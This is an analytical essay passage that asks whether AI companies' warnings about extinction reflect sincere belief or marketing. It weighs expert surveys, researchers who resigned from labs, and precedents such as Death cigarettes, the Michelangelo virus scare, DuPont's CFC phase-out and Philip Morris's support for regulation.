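Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, including seven who worked at frontier labs, four who used to, and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, so the worry was common outside the labs too. But the academics were more sceptical that automation would lead to explosive growth. The sample is small and far from random,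 since only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed, and ten came through recommendations and professional contacts.

The same gap appears in forecasts of how fast AI will improve. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, found that they expected much slower progress than the labs' leaders did. In 2025 this seemed to support the critics, because the people with shares to sell were making the boldest predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, later checked forecasts against 18 months of results. He found that AI experts had expected too little progress and company leaders slightly too much, and that a reader who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

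Todd's results show that insiders can differ from outsiders because they know more. He scored predictions about capability, so the results do not show that the leaders are right about extinction. But insiders see models months before the public does, and what they learn could also lead them to estimate a higher risk. A difference between the two groups is therefore, on its own, weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it first appears.

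### People who gave something up

Employees who leave a lab to warn about it avoid part of this problem, because they have seen its models but no longer draw its salary. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a research nonprofit and later put the chance of "doom" soon after human-level AI at 50 percent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, after resigning in September 2026, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

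Alexander says there are dozens of such people. The strength of each case as evidence depends on what the person expected to lose. Jacob Tsimerman, who is in the table, never worked at a lab. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says Tsimerman gave up mathematical research immediately after winning a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

| Person | Left | What leaving cost, or might have cost | What came next |
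|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, 2023 | His job, at the age of 75 | Full-time public warnings |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Up to $2 million in shares | A nonprofit that warns about AI |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, 2026 | Probably millions in shares, by Alexander's estimate | A thread with 24 million views |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Mathematical research, 2026 | A career in work that he saw little future for | An institute for mathematical AI safety |

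Kokotajlo's case is the best documented. He refused to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI even though he believed refusing would cost him his shares. In May 2024, after press reports about the policy, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested (already earned) shares. He may therefore have lost nothing, but the loss he expected is what matters for judging his sincerity.

Coxon's sacrifice is less certain. People who leave a company normally keep their vested shares and forfeit the rest, and Alexander writes only that Coxon "likely" gave up millions. If Coxon kept some Anthropic shares, he still had a financial interest in the company two months before it went public. The simplest version of the investment claim would then imply that his warning made him richer. It seems unlikely that he had this in mind when he accused his employer of gambling with people's lives.

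Hinton is a poor example of a large financial sacrifice, since he was at an age when most people have retired. Alexander also counts him as someone with no ties to a major AI company, but Hinton is a former insider who worked at Google for a decade and resigned only when he decided to speak out. His estimate of a 10 to 50 percent chance that AI destroys humanity is still hard to explain as salesmanship, because he had already left Google.

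People who leave can also gain attention, invitations to speak and sometimes jobs at organisations that exist to reduce AI risk. But a nonprofit salary rarely makes up for shares in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A bigger difficulty is that only some departures make the news. An engineer who leaves Anthropic because she thinks the danger is overblown has little reason to announce it, and journalists have little reason to write about her. A researcher would have to survey everyone who left to know whether leavers are more worried than stayers.

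In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon wrote about the people who stayed. He said that many executives and senior researchers phrase things in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear. If a company warned only for profit, we would expect its staff to sound more alarmed in public than in private. This is one person's account, and he was angry with both of his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, but he had spent three years working at them and was in a position to know.

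### Companies that say little about catastrophe

Meta, the French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek have all built well-known models while saying much less about extinction than Anthropic, though we might expect every AI company to use warnings if they were an easy way to raise money. Zuckerberg said in April 2024 that he didn't think anything his industry would work on in the next year came close to posing existential risks. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI.

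Their reticence doesn't seem to have kept money away, though only some of these companies needed any. Meta pays for most of its AI with advertising profits, and it borrowed another $30 billion from bond investors in October 2025. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early models, so it didn't need to impress venture capitalists. Mistral is a better test. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has long dismissed fears of extinction, now runs an AI company worth about $3 billion.

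So an AI company can raise billions without frightening anyone, though Mistral might have raised more if it had warned about the dangers of AI. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in the same month as Mistral's round, but Anthropic also had stronger models and far more revenue. A fair comparison would need two labs with similar products and sales, only one of which had given such warnings.

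These companies also had their own reasons to keep quiet about catastrophe. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have all published model weights, and strict safety rules would threaten that practice. Each company's public position therefore suits its business, which fits the narrower accusation that each lab says whatever helps it most. But Zuckerberg was already dismissing the danger in 2014, years before Meta had a large language model to protect, so his beliefs seem to be as old as Amodei's.

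### Witnesses who know one another

Several of Alexander's witnesses are not independent, which makes their number less convincing. Christiano, whom he lists among people outside the companies, was the only other member of Amodei's safety team in 2017 and had written a well-known paper on AI safety with him. Kokotajlo wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with a small group that included Alexander. Yudkowsky was already debating strategy with Amodei in 2013. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and has also funded AI Impacts, which runs the survey. Grace replies that she has little incentive to please any particular funder because money for such work has been easy to find.

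People who share friends and funders can still be sincere. But if a few persuasive people in the 2000s convinced all the rest, the views of a hundred worried experts are closer to a handful of independent opinions. The conference researchers Alexander cites are the best answer to this concern because most of them are outside the circle, but on average they have also thought less about the subject than the people in it.

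Someone without shares can also want a company to succeed. In *Against SURA* (2026), published two weeks after the essay on corporate plots, Alexander argues that if governments cannot agree on a global pause, the companies that take safety seriously should be as far ahead as possible. He also denies that worried employees of these companies are obliged to quit. He holds these views because he fears extinction, but they would also suit Anthropic's investors. An outsider who wants a company to stay ahead of its competitors is not a completely disinterested judge of why it issues warnings.

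Alexander's evidence still refutes the story that companies invented the danger of AI, because the warnings are older than the companies and people who gain nothing from them repeat them. But he goes further and concludes that all the commercial stories are false, including the one about hype. A company can use a fear its founders have held for a decade in a television commercial because the marketing department thinks it will work, and the founders' old essays would look the same whether or not it did.

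The people who call the warnings a sales pitch often have money at stake too. Public fear of AI could lead to rules that burden LeCun's company, for example. It would be unfair to dismiss him for that reason, since he was arguing against Musk's fears over dinner at Zuckerberg's house in 2014, although Facebook already employed him. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have their own motives for keeping AI unregulated and have been promoting the claim that AI safety is a "psyop". He concedes that many well-funded groups are also promoting the opposite message.

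Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal himself, is well informed but far from either camp. He agreed to join the new institute's advisory panel when Tsimerman asked him, although until recently he had worried more about climate change than about AI. He said he was less concerned than Tsimerman and did not really know how worried he ought to be.

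## Other industries that publicised dangers of their products

If warning people about a product can help sell it, companies outside AI should have discovered this too, and a few have tried something similar. Lawsuits have made some of these companies' internal documents public, so we can compare what they told the public with what their staff told one another. We can seldom do this yet with AI companies.

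### Choosing cases fairly

Both sides can find historical examples that support their view, so a researcher should write down a rule for choosing cases before looking for them. A reasonable rule would include every company that, without being legally required to, publicised a serious danger from its own product or from something its product protects against.

The rule for choosing cases has to include failures. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 companies have tried to sell products by stressing danger and only four succeeded. Someone who remembers only the successes will conclude that the tactic always works, when it failed 90 percent of the time. Nobody seems to have compiled a full list, so the cases below can show that a tactic has worked or failed, but not how often.

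Another industry is a good comparison for AI only if publicising danger makes money in the same way. An antivirus company warns about viruses to sell protection, while a cigarette company might warn about its own cigarettes to seem honest. Even if both succeed, we don't know whether investors pay more for a company whose product might end civilisation.

### What internal documents can prove

The University of California, San Francisco, keeps a public archive of more than 24 million internal documents from the tobacco, pharmaceutical, opioid, fossil fuel, food and chemical industries. *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* (Chartres, Apollonio and colleagues, 2026) explains that such documents come from lawsuits, whistleblowers and freedom-of-information laws. Researchers use them to find out what a company knew, when, and how it tried to prevent regulation. Like other internal messages, they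 are better evidence of motive than a public speech.

But people exaggerate to colleagues too. A manager may inflate the commercial benefits of a plan to win a budget for it, and one employee's memo is not a company's decision. Courts also seldom force companies that warned people honestly to disclose their files, so an archive built largely from lawsuits will contain far more evidence of concealment than of candour. Companies that have watched others lose in court may now put less in writing.

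### Death cigarettes

BJ Cunningham founded the Enlightened Tobacco Company in 1991 to sell a brand called Death, in packets with a skull and crossbones. He was £876,000 overdrawn at the time, according to The Drum's *Reliving the remarkable rise (and demise) of Death Cigarettes* (2014), and Barclays lent him more money because of the idea. The advertisements stated plainly that the product could kill smokers.

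He told journalists his motive. *Breathing new life into death* (Hague, 1994) quotes him as saying that the brand was "not cynical, but it is a marketing ploy". The company had just raised £1.5 million from investors for a relaunch. It had sold £185,000 worth of goods in the previous year and £200,000 worth in the previous week, and it forecast sales of £45 million a year by 1998. At the previous week's rate, it would have sold only £10.4 million worth in a year. The Science Museum Group's *The Enlightened Tobacco Company PLC* records that the company and the brand dissolved in 1999.

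Cunningham blames distribution for the brand's failure. The big tobacco companies controlled the shelves and didn't want a skull next to their own packets. He set up a service called Tobacco Direct to get round them, but it ended up in the High Court in 1995 (Marketing Week, *Death knell for Tobacco Direct*, 1995), and he later lost at the European Court of Justice. He may well be right, but this is also the explanation a founder would prefer. Hague wrote that the British public had ignored Death the first time round. To attract more customers at the relaunch, the company switched to the kind of tobacco most British smokers liked and made the danger less prominent by shrinking the skull.

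Death cigarettes are also a poor analogy for the claim that an AI model's danger advertises its power, because nobody took the skull as a sign of a better cigarette. Cunningham marketed the brand as honest and funny to smokers who felt persecuted. The campaign group Action on Smoking and Health thought it would appeal mainly to children who smoke for a dare. Laboratory experiments have found that a warning can increase cigarette sales by making the seller seem trustworthy, which is one likely way Death's warnings helped, if they helped at all.

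*Builders hammer together a company with coffin nails* describes a less famous brand with a similar idea. Two Americans founded Poison Inc. to sell cigarettes called Grim Reapers after reading about a smoker who won a lawsuit by saying he hadn't known that smoking would hurt him. A skull on the packet would make that hard to argue, much as a long list of risk factors protects a company from lawsuits by its shareholders.

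### Facebook and the power to persuade

Online advertising is a closer match, because the danger and the product depend on the same ability. Facebook told advertisers it could influence people, and critics feared that this influence extended to voters. Mark Zuckerberg at first said it was crazy to think that fake news on Facebook had swayed the 2016 American election.

In a 2021 essay for Harper's, Joseph Bernstein argued that Zuckerberg's company, which sells persuasion, could not keep claiming "that people aren't persuaded by its content" (quoted in *Everyone loves collecting data, nobody loves analyzing it later*, a 2021 MetaFilter discussion). He suspected that critics who called Facebook dangerously persuasive were repeating a false sales pitch. Stein's *A corrective to the disinfo corrective* reproduces a passage in which Bernstein says the deepest criticism of these companies might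 be that what they produce isn't worth very much.

Stein objects that this makes people who study how conspiracy theories spread sound like conspirators propping up the advertising business. Bernstein did think these researchers stood to gain from the alarm. Lawfare's *The Disinformation Industrial Complex* summarises his view that anxiety about bad information attracts more attention and funding than the problem deserves.

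A bigger weakness of the case as a precedent for AI is that Facebook didn't issue the warnings itself, as the rule for choosing cases requires. At most, the case shows that a company can benefit from other people's alarm, and Bernstein inferred that benefit from how the business works. Measuring it would require finding out whether advertisers paid Facebook more after reports of election meddling than they otherwise would have. That would be difficult because Facebook's sales were growing fast in those years anyway, just as it is difficult to separate the effect of a warning about Claude Mythos from the effect of the model.

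### The Michelangelo virus

Michelangelo was a computer virus that destroyed data on infected machines if anyone started them on 6 March, the artist's birthday. Researchers found it in New Zealand in early 1991, and by February 1992 it was in the news worldwide. John McAfee, whose company was the largest seller of antivirus software, was one of the reporters' main sources. In *Michelangelo fiasco*, Rosenberger (1992) compiled a day-by-day record from the news agencies.

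| Date in 1992 | Who | What he said about Michelangelo |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | John McAfee | About 6,000 sites reported it in 1991 |
| 11 February | John McAfee | It is on five million computers |
| 2 March | John McAfee | It is on over a million computers |
| 3 March | Klaus Brunnstein, University of Hamburg | It is on 25 percent of American computers, or about 15 million |
| 4 March | Peter Tippett, head of an antivirus company | You are more likely to spill coffee on your keyboard |
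| 6 March | John McAfee | It has hit at least 10,000 computers |

McAfee's last figure was 0.2 percent of his highest, five million. When a reporter asked whether he had overstated the danger, he said that many people had taken precautions. Some certainly had, and Symantec said that more than 250,000 people had obtained its free program for removing the virus. But even if every copy had cleaned an infected machine, that would account for only 5 percent of the five million. AT&T lost data on two of its about 250,000 personal computers.

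The best evidence on the Michelangelo virus comes from measurements made before its trigger date. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes how IBM tracked infections on several hundred thousand office computers. IBM's researchers had found that Michelangelo was not very common, and estimated that about as many machines would lose data that day through ordinary disk failures as through the virus. When worried people checked their computers, they found an older virus called Stoned about three times as often as Michelangelo.

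The antivirus industry profited from the scare. White and colleagues report that people queued around the block for its software and that some shops sold out. This is the clearest precedent for a warning that was both exaggerated and profitable.

It is much less clear that anyone exaggerated for profit. Brunnstein, a university researcher, gave the highest estimate, while Tippett, who sold antivirus software, played the threat down. IBM also made antivirus software. In Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee & Michelangelo*, a former colleague of McAfee's recalls that McAfee told a reporter the number could be 5,000 or five million and that there was no way to know. If so, the press was responsible for picking the larger number, but that doesn't explain why McAfee then said on national television that over a million systems were infected. Martin Tibor, a data recovery consultant who had telephoned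 reporters about the virus, conceded that he had partly hoped for business but said his main aim was to warn people. He reported that the calls had brought him one client.

Antivirus companies did not create the Michelangelo virus, and customers who feared it could buy software to remove it. Warnings about AI hacking are similar when the company issuing them also sells a model for finding security flaws, as Anthropic does. Outside tests have supported Anthropic's claims about Mythos far better than IBM's measurements supported the claims about Michelangelo. Warnings of extinction don't fit this pattern, because AI companies have no product to sell that would prevent it.

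### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators, insulating foam and aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but meanwhile argued that restrictions would endanger an $8 billion industry. In 1986 it began calling for international limits.

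Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that profit was a major reason for the change. CFCs were no longer very profitable. Consumer pressure and an American ban on most aerosol uses had left factories with too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted prices had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. If customers bought half as much gas at five times the price, revenue would be two and a half times as high. But nobody would pay that much while CFCs remained legal, so the new market depended on governments banning them. Small producers, especially in developing countries, lacked the technology to compete in that market.

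The science had changed too. British researchers discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began an internal assessment, which found that growing production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. Management accepted their advice that production should not grow, and DuPont announced its new position that September.

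The dates in 1988 help to separate the two motives. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* reports that on 4 March DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month an international panel reported that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The price of substitutes can hardly have changed much in three weeks, so the new evidence probably explains the timing. Commercial interest helps to explain why the decision was so easy. A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effects that week, which may be true, since the company had been planning for substitutes for two years.

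DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes. Electronics manufacturers learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to skip cleaning, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. The strategy still seems to have made sense to the company. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes a DuPont manager as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle", and reports that the company also backed limits on a later generation of coolants.

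Historians know less about DuPont's reasoning than about the tobacco companies'. Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on DuPont officials who volunteered to talk to them and had reason to stress the science. The case is still a good precedent for a company supporting a rule that is both justified and profitable.

### Philip Morris asks for regulation

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, opposed regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration for years, then began to campaign for it. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) reports that in 2000 the company also became the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine is addictive. Doctors had been saying so for years, so the admission revealed nothing new.

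We know a lot about why Philip Morris supported regulation because litigation made its internal documents public. According to Landman in PR Watch, company lawyer Mark Berlind recommended supporting regulation in 1998 to preserve the principle that adults may choose to take the risks of smoking. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, a study of the company's documents, found that its bad image was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. The company hoped that regulation would make it look responsible and improve its position in court. UCSF (2005) reported that in the company's own market research, 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe.

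A 2001 memo explicitly called the campaign for regulation an opportunity to improve Philip Morris's image. It predicted that other tobacco companies would oppose regulation, which would let Philip Morris "distinguish itself from its competitors as a good corporate citizen". SourceWatch's *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco* reproduces the passage. Critics suspect Anthropic of a similar plan.

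The memo is weaker evidence than it looks, because its author worked for an outside public relations firm, and such firms write about public relations whatever their clients' motives. Suppose a company that wanted regulation for its image would have such a memo in its files with probability 0.6, and a company with other reasons would have one with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises an even chance that image was the motive to 67 percent. If the second probability were only 0.06, the ratio would be 10 and the chance would rise to 91 percent. Berlind's paper is better evidence, because he worked for the company and was advising it on what to do. Several documents by different people also agree, which strengthens the evidence.

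Congress passed the law in June 2009. It required graphic warnings and restricted marketing to young people, but it also barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or requiring companies to remove all the nicotine. Most new products needed the agency's approval, but those already on sale in February 2007 did not. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, argue that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market, which Philip Morris led. All three opposed the industry, and Eubanks had led the government's racketeering case against it, so they were inclined to suspect that the law served its interests, but the provisions they list are in the law.

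Philip Morris also offered programmes to help people stop smoking. In *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017) found that the company began paying for the programmes aimed at young people partly because it was concerned about regulation.

### The commoner pattern is denial

Most companies with a dangerous product have played the danger down. In December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel, alarmed by two studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, they set up a research committee to insist that nobody had proved the link. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton helped them.

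John Hill, the founder of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, had given up smoking in the early 1940s for his health. Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* describes how Hill and his colleagues decided against simply advertising that cigarettes were safe, because everyone knows that advertisers want to sell something. Instead, they looked for scientists who already doubted the evidence. More than fifty years later, an American appeals court upheld a ruling that the tobacco companies had committed fraud. It found that the companies "knew of their falsity" when they made their statements, and the courts had a large number of internal documents to support this finding.

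*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* discusses a 1989 planning document which shows that British tobacco companies knew their voluntary marketing codes did not work. The companies promoted the codes to head off binding laws and gain access to governments. This is a precedent for the suspicion that AI companies make safety commitments to escape regulation, though it doesn't show that they do.

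The fossil fuel industry also cast doubt on the dangers of its products. Exxon's scientists were predicting global warming fairly accurately by the early 1980s, but the company later spent years emphasising how uncertain it was. An oil company gains nothing by frightening people about the climate, because the harm from warming doesn't make its petrol seem any better.

In the same decade that DuPont campaigned against CFCs, it hid the danger of PFOA, a chemical in the PFAS family. Chartres and colleagues recount that in 1980 DuPont, which made and used PFOA, learned that two of eight employees who had been pregnant while working there had given birth to children with eye or facial defects. It told employees it knew of no evidence that their exposure was harmful, and American companies did not finish phasing PFOA out until 2015. The evidence about CFCs was already public, unlike the evidence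 about PFOA, but DuPont also expected to profit from replacing CFCs.

Kayser-Bril may be right that AI companies have broken with this tradition, but the lack of precedent is a reason to start out doubtful. The companies' defenders face the same problem, because companies that loudly and sincerely warn the public about their main product are just as hard to find. AI companies are therefore unusual, but we can't tell why from the history of denial.

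### How close the cases are to AI

| Case | Who was in danger | Did the seller also sell a remedy? | Would it burden rivals? | Did the company seek limits on its main product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death cigarettes | Customers | No | No | No |
| Facebook | Voters | No | No | Not on advertising in general |
| Antivirus companies, 1992 | Computer owners | Yes | No | No |
| DuPont and CFCs | Everyone | Yes, substitutes | Yes, small producers | On CFCs, about 2 percent of its sales |
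| Philip Morris and the FDA | Smokers and people near them | It offered help with quitting | Yes, those with new products | Yes, but not a ban |
| Tobacco companies from 1953 | Smokers and people near them | No | No | No, they fought them |
| Fossil fuel companies | Everyone | Rarely | No | Mostly fought them |
| Frontier labs | Everyone, including their own staff | For hacking, but not for extinction | Some of their proposals would | Yes, including a slowdown |

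The claim that warnings help companies win favourable regulation has the best precedents. DuPont and Philip Morris both asked for regulation that suited them, and researchers can document much of their thinking. But in both cases outsiders had already warned of the dangers, and the companies supported regulation after resisting it for years. AI leaders were warning about extinction before most politicians had thought about it. DuPont also had a more profitable product ready to replace the one it wanted to restrict, while a slowdown in AI would delay the models OpenAI and Anthropic depend on.

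The careful-company version of the hype hypothesis also has good precedent. In 1996 Philip Morris began an 11-year plan called Project Sunrise to restore its reputation as a responsible company. Glantz and colleagues report that one of its aims was to recruit good staff, which is a loose precedent for the claim that warnings help with recruitment. A company that wants to look responsible has to admit that its product carries some danger, but Philip Morris admitted only dangers that were already common knowledge.

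The distraction claim has weaker support. Tobacco companies diverted attention from the evidence by asking for more research, which is a different tactic from pointing to a greater danger. Kayser-Bril's example is the hyperloop, a proposed system for moving passengers in capsules through tubes. He says that Elon Musk promoted it in 2013 to derail plans for a high-speed railway in California. If Kayser-Bril is right about the motive, Musk distracted people with an exciting promise rather than a warning of danger.

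The two claims that critics of AI companies make most often, that danger advertises a product's power and that it attracts investment, have the least precedent. Facebook's critics may have helped it by exaggerating its influence, but the company did not ask them to. The maker of Death cigarettes raised £1.5 million from investors, but the brand joked about a danger that every smoker already knew, and the investors did not expect that danger to stop them from collecting their profits.
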